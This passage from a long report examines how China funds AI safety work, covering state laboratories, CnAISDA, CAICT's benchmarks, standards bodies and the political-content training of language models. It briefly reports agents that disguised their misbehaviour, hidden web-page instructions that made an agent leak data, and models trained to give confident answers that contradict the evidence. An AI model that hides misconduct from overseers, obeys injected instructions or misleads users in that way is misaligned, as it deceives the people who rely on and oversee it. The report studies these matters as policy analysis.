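In principle, this puts alignment closer to the center of the research. *In Situ Bidirectional Human-Robot Value Alignment* (2022), by Yuan, Gao, Zheng and colleagues, including Zhu, is a good example. People played a game with a team of scout robots that were not told the player's priorities, such as finishing quickly or exploring more ground. The robots proposed and explained actions, and used the player's feedback to infer those priorities. This is alignment research, but the game had a short list of possible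 goals. The institute hopes to build a powerful general system, whose goals would be much harder to check. It is not known how much of the institute's public money goes to each kind of work.

### Beijing's dedicated safety bodies

Several bodies set up the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance in September 2024 under Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its English abbreviation, Beijing-AISI, suggests that it was meant to become the equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes. Its early plans included a "Safe AI Foundation Model" and a system for assessing ethics and safety.

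More recently, the institute has worked on AI agents. When the agent software OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026, government agencies warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. According to Concordia AI, the institute produced a tool for auditing the software's security. This work is closer to AI security than to alignment.

According to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. Superalignment usually means aligning systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The city presented the laboratory as part of a "collaborative innovation matrix" for AI safety governance, and added an AI safety hub in July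 2026. No funding figures are known for the institute, the key laboratory, the matrix or the hub.

Counting each of these names as a separate research center with its own staff would be a mistake, because a city can create a new safety laboratory by giving existing groups a shared title and a modest grant. The key laboratory's partners already employ professors, and the central government already funds the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sharing a title and a grant may be a good use of money if it gets alignment researchers and psychologists to work together, but it doesn't mean that Beijing is paying for several full-sized safety institutes.

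### Safety institutions or capability laboratories?

Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and the Beijing Institute for General AI are best described as capability laboratories that also work on safety. BAAI's June 2026 conference illustrates this balance. HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* lists new base models, software for running AI on different chips, and robots and other embodied agents. Safety was a subject of the keynote talks. This fits the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) judgment that Chinese leaders had signaled concern about AI safety but were giving immediate priority to innovation and economic growth.

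The dedicated bodies come closer to being safety institutions, but their resources are the least certain. Some may have been competing to become China's official AI safety institute. The government instead backed CnAISDA, a network most of whose members IAPS had already described.

It arguably doesn't matter much whether safety researchers have their own institute. In a capability laboratory, they have access to powerful models, large computing clusters and colleagues who know how the models were trained. A separate institute with a small grant would have to ask for all of this. The framework supports this argument, since testing more than 20 models takes engineers and computing power that a small university group may lack.

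This arrangement makes safety teams less independent. A team that finds a serious problem in its own laboratory's model has to persuade a director who also wants to release that model. Zhou's public statements suggest he would listen, but a director's good intentions offer little protection if the city starts judging the laboratory on how well its models compete.

Estimates of safety spending depend heavily on how laboratories are counted. Suppose a laboratory has an annual budget of 500 million yuan and spends 5 percent of it, or 25 million yuan, on safety. That is nearly six times the estimated 4.4 million yuan for the safety topics in the larger recent AI call from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC). An analyst who counted the laboratory's whole budget as safety spending would get a figure 20 times too high, and one who counted only grants would get zero. The budget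 and the percentage are made up because neither is known well enough for any of these laboratories.

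## Does China's national AI safety association have money of its own?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has no known budget or staff of its own. Eight institutions launched it in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its members, which include Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), appear to pay for its activities from their own budgets.

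### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023 at the Bletchley summit, which a Chinese delegation attended. A small group of well-connected Chinese experts then began to want their own institute, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews. Several Chinese panelists spoke in favor of one at BAAI's conference in June 2024. A month later, the Party's Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety, which some took as a sign of support from top leaders.

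Groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network." That is a literal translation of the association's current Chinese name.

China also had a practical reason to act. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose ten founding members did not include China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) concludes that China could not formally join such work partly because it had no AI safety institute.

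The launch took place on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance reported in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) that it organized the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, another member. The association presented six proposals there. In one, it called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten humanity and encouraged countries to invest more in safety research. None included a funding pledge by the association itself.

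### Members and people

Three of the eight members are academic: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three are state-backed laboratories: BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), are research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Zeng's Beijing institute is not a member, although Zeng is one of the association's listed experts.

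Unlike the others, CCID had played little part in international AI policy. It provides support services to more than 20 organizations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might also provide them to CnAISDA, or that the government wanted someone to speak for industrial development among so many safety advocates.

The best-known people behind the association are at Tsinghua. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public voice. The computer scientist Andrew Yao gives it scientific standing, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar, advises the State Council. At the launch, DigiChina found ten experts on the association's website but no director and no description of the experts' roles. The association's address and telephone number belonged to Tsinghua.

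### Budget, staff and legal status

Fu wrote in February 2025 that the association had government support. Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation center at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, was the first official to say so publicly. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, he said that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government," according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). That could mean money, or only permission and political backing.

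The association's ties to the ministries are similarly unclear. The industry ministry has the clearest link, since it oversees two of the members. Singer and colleagues thought the NDRC might be its sponsor, and Huo's appearance a month later made that somewhat more likely.

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that the association had dedicated staff, research teams or a separate budget. That October, the same three researchers reported in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) that the association still had no staff or budget of its own and that its website was still only in English. For comparison, the British government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff.

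No evidence of a budget has appeared since. In July 2026 the association held a closed-door meeting on frontier AI safety during the World AI Conference. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University calls the association a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), which mentions no secretariat or funds.

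DigiChina found no clear sign that the association was a formal government office, and it may not be a separate legal entity. If it is not, it generally could not sign contracts or employ people, and Tsinghua or another member would have to do so on its behalf. The association has issued no known call for research proposals, and no known rule allows it to commission research or to require a company to hand over a model for testing.

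### How a network differs from an institute

An appropriation is money that a government budgets for a particular body. An institute with an appropriation can hire people, rent computing power and pay outsiders to study a problem. If its director decides that deception by AI models is urgent, the institute can assign ten people to study it the following month.

A network without its own appropriation has to persuade its members to contribute. If each of CnAISDA's eight members lent it five researchers, the association would have 40 people working in its name but no budget, because the members would still pay their salaries. Any member could recall its researchers when it needed them for something else.

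The July 2026 meeting seems to have worked this way. Three Tsinghua units and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies co-hosted it, and more than 70 people came, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India. Yao presented safety benchmarks and automated tests his Tsinghua team had developed. Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, spoke on safety benchmarking, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for rating safety capability. All this research came from members' own teams.

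An estimate of Chinese safety spending should therefore put CnAISDA at zero and count its members' work under their own budgets. Adding a separate figure for CnAISDA would count the same researchers twice.

Canada, France and India have also used the network model. It spares a government from choosing among competing institutions and gives foreign institutes a single organization to contact. But it is a poor way to pay for expensive work that no member particularly wants to do, such as testing every new Chinese model before release.

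### The functions of a safety institute

In its 2024 study, IAPS divided the work of the British and American institutes into technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation. It recommended five Chinese bodies as the most promising counterparts for foreign institutes.

| Body | What IAPS recommended it for | Part of CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Evaluations | Yes |
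| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Technical research, evaluations and international cooperation | Yes |
| TC260 | Standards | No |
| Institute for AI International Governance | International cooperation | Yes, through Tsinghua |
| BAAI | International cooperation | Yes |

The association includes four of the five bodies, but not TC260, which writes the standards. IAPS chose these bodies for work they were already doing, and most had been doing it for years before the Paris launch, so their membership is not evidence that the government had put new money into safety.

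### CAICT and its tests

CAICT can assign its permanent staff to a new safety test without first winning a grant. Neither its core funding for AI safety nor the number of people who do the testing is known.

Much of CAICT's influence comes from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose secretariat it hosts. According to SESEC (2024), the alliance was founded in 2017 under the guidance of four government bodies and had 1,102 members by November 2024. CAICT recruits companies for its tests through the alliance, so it can access their products without needing legal power over them.

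One of its most informative evaluations dates from July 2025 and covered models that write computer code. CAICT took 15 models from three Chinese developers: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It put each through several safety and security tests and then assigned it to one of four risk classes. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) gives the results:

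| Risk class | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models were therefore at medium or high risk. This is a fairly harsh verdict from a state institute on some of the country's leading developers, and it suggests that CAICT tests models seriously. The work counts under the middle rule, and arguably under the narrow one too, because the dangers it covered included misuse for cyberattacks. But CAICT anonymizes most of the results it reports, so a hospital or bank often cannot use them to choose a model.

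CAICT's other tests cover different meanings of *anquan*. CAICT reported that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers used prompts designed to draw it out. With Ant Group, it also examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before answering and found sensitive categories in 6 percent of cases, which it called a new kind of content security risk. So the same institute, possibly with the same staff, does some work that belongs in the middle count and some that belongs only in the broad one.

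It is harder to tell whether CAICT is paying more attention to severe risks. Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI found in 2025 that the benchmark had narrowed, but he has withdrawn that finding because he had missed the coding tests. Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, counts those tests and still considers the results published in 2025 narrower than the original 2024 benchmark.

In February 2026 CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The older version covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. The new one adds AI agents, uses in sectors such as energy and finance, and "frontier safety," which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its stated scope is much closer to what the British institute tests.

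CAICT has been slower to run the new tests. Its first results for 2026 were on agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia found no indication of when CAICT would publish results for all the frontier risks.

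Companies volunteer for these evaluations. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited them to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results. It offered to test products including smartphones, coding models and platforms for developing AI. Companies that expect to fail can stay away, so the results are a poor guide to the whole industry. It is also unclear whether companies pay a fee. If they do, counting the program as state spending would overstate the government's share.

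### A second benchmark from the same ministry

In July 2026 another body under the industry ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began building its own benchmark. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it will cover 31 risks in five categories. The centre plans to judge models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

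The design combines human oversight with automated stress tests and fuzzing, in which a program sends a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks. The centre wants to use it to control hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks. Most of this fits the middle rule, except the content and privacy checks. None of the six headings refers to weapons or loss of control, though some of the 31 risks may.

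The centre justified the project by saying that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs. CAICT had released its own much larger benchmark five months earlier, so the industry ministry now seems to be supporting two overlapping projects. Some duplication is useful in testing, since one team may catch what another missed. The two institutes could also be competing for the same role.

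The centre published a notice on a Monday asking companies and experts to help build the benchmark, with applications due on Tuesday. The short deadline suggests that the centre already had partners in mind. The notice, as Chen describes it, does not say how much the state will spend or whether the partners will receive any of the money.

### The standards group of 2026

TC260 announced its AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Until then a group on emerging technologies had handled most of this work alongside subjects such as quantum computing. The new group's leaders come from five state-linked bodies:

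| Role | Person | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Vice-chair | Wei Kai | CAICT |
| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen | CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security |
| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center |

Zhou and Wei also appear on CnAISDA's website, so the association has an informal link to the standards process even though TC260 is not a member. The other three leaders come from cybersecurity or police bodies, which mainly have experience with hackers, criminals and leaks, though the leaders themselves may well care about models that escape control.

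The priorities TC260 published on 4 April reflect this mix. They include safety guardrails, agents, risk grading for AI applications, ways to assess a developer's security capability, services that imitate human personalities, and data protection. A standard on agents could require developers to limit what an agent may do without human approval, which would help prevent loss of control. Data protection belongs only in the broad count.

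WG9 has no known research budget. Its leaders all hold posts elsewhere, and their employers presumably pay for much of their work on it. Its influence on funding is probably indirect. Once a standard requires a test, developers have a reason to pay for the test, and state institutes have a reason to request money to improve it.

### A diplomatic front or the start of an institution?

Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA mainly as a way for China to take part in international discussions, and think the government backed it largely for that reason. They found few signs of a domestic role. Its English-only website and launch in Paris fit this view. Elmgren and colleagues point out that the association was not set up to do significant research, evaluations or policy work on its own, although many observers had expected the Third Plenum's call for oversight to lead to a body that tested advanced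 models.

Calling the association a front goes too far, though, because the people who built it had warned about catastrophic AI risks for years, some of them in China as well as abroad. China's leaders also conducted their most important AI diplomacy of 2026 elsewhere, so the association is at most a specialist channel for safety researchers. In July of that year, 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that concentrates on helping developing countries build and use AI.

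Two analysts who attended the World AI Conference that month give different impressions of it in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of essays by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026). Paul Triolo argues that China is building a distributed system and that foreigners were wrong to look for a single institute. In his account, Shanghai develops the technical tools for testing models, while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how to turn them into standards. He sees the association's launch as a milestone in building this system.

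Alvin Wang Graylin is more skeptical. His contacts close to the regulators still used "safety" mainly to mean security and control of information. He found that AI developers generally treated safety as following rules and gave little priority to loss of control, though some safety institutions were paying more attention to it.

The two accounts are compatible, since Triolo looked mostly at specialist institutions and Graylin at regulators and companies. Triolo also concedes that the system he describes has a large gap, as he found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory, probably the system's most capable tester, can legally demand to see another developer's model before release.

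Company pledges are another disputed sign of commitment. The 17 companies that signed the alliance's commitments in December 2024 promised, among other things, to give resources to dedicated safety teams. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT then asked them to report by March 2025 on how those teams were organized and what data they used for safety tests. CnAISDA hosted the release of an expanded version of the commitments in July 2025.

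Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and some other major companies were missing from this second round. A reader commented below the article that the new text was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first set of commitments. Concordia's account partly supports this objection. It describes a website where five more companies had joined the original 17, with summaries of 43 practices for meeting the commitments. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest. But Concordia also found the summaries too general to show what any one company was doing, so the website is not strong evidence of compliance.

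The evidence on funding favors the skeptics about CnAISDA itself. Almost 18 months after its launch, the association had no known staff, computing power or access to unreleased models, all of which a government would eventually have to give a national testing institute. It could still become a larger body, since Britain's institute grew out of an earlier task force. If China does expand its testing, the money may well go to CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory, which already have engineers.

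A body like CnAISDA may soon have a new task. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The report does not name the Chinese organization that will run the channel. That organization will need experts on call who can quickly judge how serious an incident is. If CnAISDA ran the channel, it would have to borrow those experts from its members.

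## How much of the money goes to content control and political values in language models?

No published figure shows how much the Chinese state spends on controlling what language models say about politics. The state sets the requirements, and the companies that build the models pay most of the cost of meeting them. Public money supports the institutes that write the tests, the state media laboratories that study online content, and some of the official texts that models train on, but no budget for this work is known for any of them.

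Political demand for content control is strong. In the Party journal *Qiushi* in December 2026, Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), repeated Xi Jinping's warning that the Party cannot hold power for long unless it masters the internet. Zhuang wrote that regulators used to deal mainly with information and now must also govern data, algorithms, large models and AI agents.

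### The filing test

Under rules from July 2023, a company must file a generative AI service with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public if the service could influence opinion or mobilize people. According to Concordia AI, the company tests its model against a bank of risky questions and gives regulators access before release. The provincial cyberspace office must approve the filing first, then the CAC. An app that only calls another company's approved model goes through a simpler registration with a local office.

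The CAC had approved 302 services by the end of 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total a year later at 748. By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, plus 955 registered apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC approved almost 500 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

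TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out the test criteria in a technical document in February 2024. It then turned them into a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
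|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

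Even the first group is not purely political, since most countries don't want chatbots to promote terrorism. But no entry mentions weapons of mass destruction, help with hacking or loss of control, though an assessor could place some weapons questions under terrorism or national security.

The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions and updates them every month. They include at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions and check the answers by hand, then do the same with software. In both checks, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

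A separate test covers refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of questions drawn from one bank and no more than 5 percent of those drawn from another, which includes questions on China's political system, national image, history and heroic martyrs. A model that declined to discuss Chinese politics would therefore fail, so developers have to teach their models which political questions to answer and what to say.

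### Where public money comes in

The most obvious recipient is the State Key Laboratory of Communication Content Cognition at People's Daily Online, the internet arm of the Party's main newspaper. State key laboratories normally receive central government support, but this one's budget is unknown.

The group's products are easier to find than its research spending. At a forum in June 2026, People's Daily Online launched a platform that helps media organizations prepare text for training AI, People's Daily reported. Its partners belong to an alliance to build a collection of texts that reflects "mainstream values." China Telecom provides the cloud service, the AI company iFlytek supplies tools for cleaning and labeling data, and Peking University helps develop standards.

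At the same forum, a People's Daily technology company launched a machine that uses the newspaper's "mainstream values" corpus to help government offices and state-owned companies draft and check official documents. When a ministry buys one, public money from an equipment budget pays for political alignment. An article in People's Daily (2026) justified such products on the grounds that large models can guide public opinion and shape how people think, but also carry a risk of "value deviation."

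The CAC has sponsored a more general collection, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus. The fourth version came out in September 2026 and contains 120 gigabytes of data, according to ITHome's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026). The Cyber Security Association of China compiled it under CAC guidance with the national cybersecurity emergency team (CNCERT) and companies including Baidu, iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Developers can download it after registering. Neither the cost of the corpus nor the share paid by the state is public.

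If the corpus is plain text, it holds roughly 40 billion Chinese characters of vetted writing. Leading developers train on trillions of words and word fragments, so the corpus could not determine a large model's political views by volume alone. It would have more influence if a developer trained on it repeatedly or saved it for the later stages of training.

Propaganda money also reaches academics through the National Social Science Fund, which is run by an office under the Party's Propaganda Department. The fund's list of major project topics for 2024 opens with more than 20 on Xi Jinping's thought, Marxism and Party history, none of them about AI. But the fund pays for some work on training data. In a 2026 paper on public corpora for AI, Zheng Lei and Yang Tao of Fudan University credit one of the fund's major projects, on opening up government data. They argue that such corpora should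 be legitimate and fair as well as technically usable.

Technology programs also fund research on models' values. At Tsinghua, Lü Liyuan and colleagues compared ways of measuring the value leanings of large models under a New Generation AI megaproject grant for the ethics and standardization of AI "social experiments." The National Key Research and Development Program, a Shanghai city science program and Shanghai AI Laboratory supported *Flames* (2023), the early test of Chinese models' values. The papers don't list the grant amounts.

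CNCERT and the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the national standard, and presumably paid for their staff's time out of core funding. The only published sum close to police research is the 375 million yuan for the science ministry's social governance program. In the program's call for proposals, MOST (2023) reserved 15 million yuan for three projects by young scientists on public safety technology and social governance. Nothing links the program to language models, so an estimate of spending on content control should leave it out.

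The state probably spends more on enforcement than on research. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. That work takes many officials and contractors, but it doesn't belong in a research total because it is policing.

### How a developer makes a model comply

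Under the standard, developers must first sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy." They then filter what remains with keywords, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and manual checks. AI companies elsewhere use the same methods to remove private data or instructions for making weapons.

A developer can also train a model on approved material. *Adversarial Alignment* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Minzu University of China, a state university in Beijing, to build a model that would take official positions on sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. The researchers further trained a Chinese version of Meta's Llama 3 on 33.7 gigabytes of official news, government websites, policies, meeting records and books.

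Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model by training it on examples of good answers. They took some examples directly from foreign ministry press briefings. They used another model to turn other official texts into either questions with approved answers or unacceptable statements with rebuttals. In one example, the statement is that Pakistan is neutral on Taiwan, and the rebuttal cites Pakistan's support for China's position.

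Many developers then use preference training, in which people or AI systems compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This is a central method of alignment research. Depending on the raters' instructions, it can reward a model for admitting uncertainty or for defending government policy.

Gao and colleagues used a related method with three models. An "attacker" wrote provocative questions about sensitive topics, an "actor" answered them, and a "critic" removed answers that were evasive, incomplete or off-message. This produced 64,238 training examples. To get the attacker to write such questions, they trained it on harmful answers from Safe RLHF, a dataset alignment researchers had created to make models safer.

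They then scored models on 174 questions. An answer fully in line with China's mainstream values and from China's perspective got five points, a neutral answer three, a contrary or false answer one, and a failure to answer zero.

| Model | Average in Chinese | Average in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model | 4.80 | 4.59 |
| The same model without the attacker stage | 3.72 | 2.06 |
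| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B | 4.40 | 3.60 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 2.86 | 2.10 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM2.5-7B | 1.59 | 1.51 |

The attacker stage made a large difference, especially in English. But a small Qwen model scored the answers, and the team had also used Qwen models as attacker and actor, so the judge may have favored answers like its own. InternLM's low score is surprising because a state-funded laboratory built the model. It may have declined to answer many questions, and each refusal would have scored zero.

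Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Censorship and safety work also use the same techniques here, including those for avoiding needless refusals. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for nerve agent recipes but still help with chemistry homework, or to refuse prompts that call for Taiwan's independence but still discuss the island's geography.

The last layer of control is filtering on the finished service. The standard's testing guide calls for developers to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models (2025)* tested DeepSeek-R1 through the company's own programming interface, using prompts on 646 politically sensitive topics and 20 harmless ones. The interface sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

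Running an open model locally avoids that kind of filter but doesn't remove what the model learned in training. According to the research review in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1's censorship appeared in several languages and carried over to smaller models trained on its answers.

| Step | Also useful for alignment or safety | No use beyond censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Classifiers that find dangerous or private material | Lists of banned political phrases |
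| Fine-tuning | Methods for writing and checking example answers | Rebuttals of criticism of the government |
| Preference training | Learning from human ratings and AI critics | Scoring guides that reward the official viewpoint |
| Refusal training | Ways to reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals | The choice of political topics to refuse |
| Output filters | Software that screens for malware or self-harm | Blocks on the names of dissidents and protests |

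Interpretability tools can also serve both purposes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal workings of different models and found a "Chinese government alignment" feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. It measured the feature's effect on the models' answers to 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. An outside auditor could use such a feature to detect censorship, and a developer could use it to strengthen the censorship.

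Some projects are harder to classify as either political control or alignment research. *C-VARC* (2025) is a collection of 257,609 short rules of conduct from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing's dedicated AI safety institute. Its three dimensions and 12 core values match the structure of the Party's official list of core socialist values. But the researchers tested it on sensitive themes outside politics, where five Chinese annotators chose the answers consistent with the rules at least 87.5 percent of the time. Training on the rules also improved two models' scores on a separate test of Chinese moral judgment, by about 3 and 13 percentage points. Teaching a model the moral views of its users is an alignment problem, even if the rules follow the Party's outline.

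### From refusals to official answers

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed recent measurement in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested seven Chinese and two foreign models that can interpret images, using 200 pictures on ten subjects, including Xinjiang, Tibet, Taiwan and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Of these pictures, 45 were less sensitive controls, such as the standard portrait of Mao. They asked questions in Chinese and English and repeated each one three times, for a total of 21,708 trials including some additional experiments.

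Two AI judges decided separately whether a model had refused and whether it had advanced the government's account. A model can advance that account without refusing, for example by describing the man who faced the tanks in 1989 as part of "a military parade." Three human experts checked a sample of 200 trials, and their majority view matched the AI labels 89.2 percent of the time.

Chinese models gave the official account between 1.6 and 3.2 times as often as the foreign ones, depending on the judge. The official account was most common, at 36.5 percent of answers, when the researchers asked about a person or subject by name without showing a picture. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while official framing rose. Users may not notice when a fluent answer leaves out what happened, whereas they can see a refusal and look elsewhere.

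The filing test could have encouraged this change, since it penalizes models that refuse too many questions about China. The scale that Gao and colleagues used also discourages refusals, because it scores them lower than answers that contradict the government. But the four Qwen models also differ in size and design, and Yang and colleagues did not test what caused the shift. All nine models were fairly small, so larger commercial systems may behave differently.

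Deliberate political training is also only part of the explanation. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing, and the effect was about as strong in the foreign models. Meta did not have to pass a CAC test, so the effect probably comes from the large amount of official material in Chinese-language training data. Decades of ordinary censorship have shaped that data without any spending from AI budgets.

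An earlier study by Pan and Xu, which Yang and colleagues summarize, compared nine text models on 145 political questions. It measured refusals, answer length and complete inaccuracy. Pan and Xu attributed the gap between Chinese and foreign models to the 2023 rules and their enforcement.

### Should this count as safety research?

The first argument against counting content control as safety research is that its purpose is different. Alignment researchers generally want a model to give answers that the evidence supports. Training it to call detention facilities in Xinjiang "vocational training centers" teaches it to give a confident answer that contradicts the evidence. If a funder called that safety research, a larger safety budget could pay for less honest models.

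Official standards and research datasets make it easy to confuse content control with safety research. CSET's translation of a draft standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, carries a warning that the standard's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm. Yang and colleagues raise a similar objection to ChineseSafe, a benchmark of 205,000 items that treats political content as a safety category. Compliance also takes up staff time. An engineer who updates a list of banned words every week has less time to test whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being monitored.

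Defenders of a broader count can argue that content control has given China regulatory powers that other safety work needs. Shanghai AI Laboratory may have no legal right to see another company's unreleased model, but the CAC already gets access to public chatbots before they launch. Developers also have to search for backdoors, monitor for malicious inputs and repeat their safety assessment after a major update, and all of these duties would be useful for controlling severe risks.

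The CAC has already used filing to address a harm that has little to do with politics. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on emotional AI companions that ban virtual partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The rules took effect in July, and a service of this general type was among the 133 that completed filing in September and October.

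Some of the same people work on both content rules and severe risks. The standard's drafters include a Yang Min, apparently the computer scientist whose team at Fudan built AutoControl Arena, a system for testing AI agents. His team found that weaker agents tended to cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to disguise their misbehavior. TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents in 2026 that identifies 11 threats, proposes eight standards, and covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

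This is good evidence that the institutions can take on other risks, but the filing test is less suited to them. The score is an average, so a model could fail all 50 questions about one risk in a bank of 2,000 and lose only about 2.5 percentage points. That may be tolerable for copyright, but a single complete answer on growing a dangerous virus could be disastrous. The test also mainly measures what a model says, while testing for loss of control requires watching what an agent does over many steps.

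Content control should therefore stay out of the narrower counts, and shared tools are best classified by what researchers use them for. A grant for a filter that its developers test on weapons instructions belongs in the middle count, even if a company later uses the same code to block political slogans. The "mainstream values" corpus and the CAC's approval of chatbots don't belong there. Both could reduce China's cost of regulating severe risks later, but possible future savings shouldn't be counted as money the state has already spent on those risks.

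## What do the military and security services pay for?

China's military, police and state security ministry pay for AI that flies drones, analyzes intelligence, monitors people and defends networks. Some of this money goes toward making the systems reliable, and some toward protection against hostile uses of AI. No public study gives the share spent on robustness, testing or security, and most of the budgets are secret.

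### How defense money reaches researchers

In 2017 Xi Jinping told China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to speed up its "intelligentization," or use of AI and related technology, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, and two of the commission's bodies fund research outside the civilian system. Its Science and Technology Commission supports early-stage ideas, and its Equipment Development Department pays for "pre-research" on technology that future weapons may need. Neither body publishes how much it spends on AI safety.

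Defense key laboratories each receive longer-term support to work on a military problem. One at the military's National University of Defense Technology specializes in automated target recognition. Seven public universities supervised by the industry ministry, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, also work closely with the PLA.

Civilian scientists can get defense money through the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC). It runs a joint fund called NSAF with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Researchers compete for these grants much as they do for ordinary ones. It is unclear how much of the fund goes to AI.

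Finally, military units and defense companies buy products and short research projects from outside suppliers. They publish notices for some of these purchases so that new suppliers can bid, which makes procurement the easiest of these channels to study.

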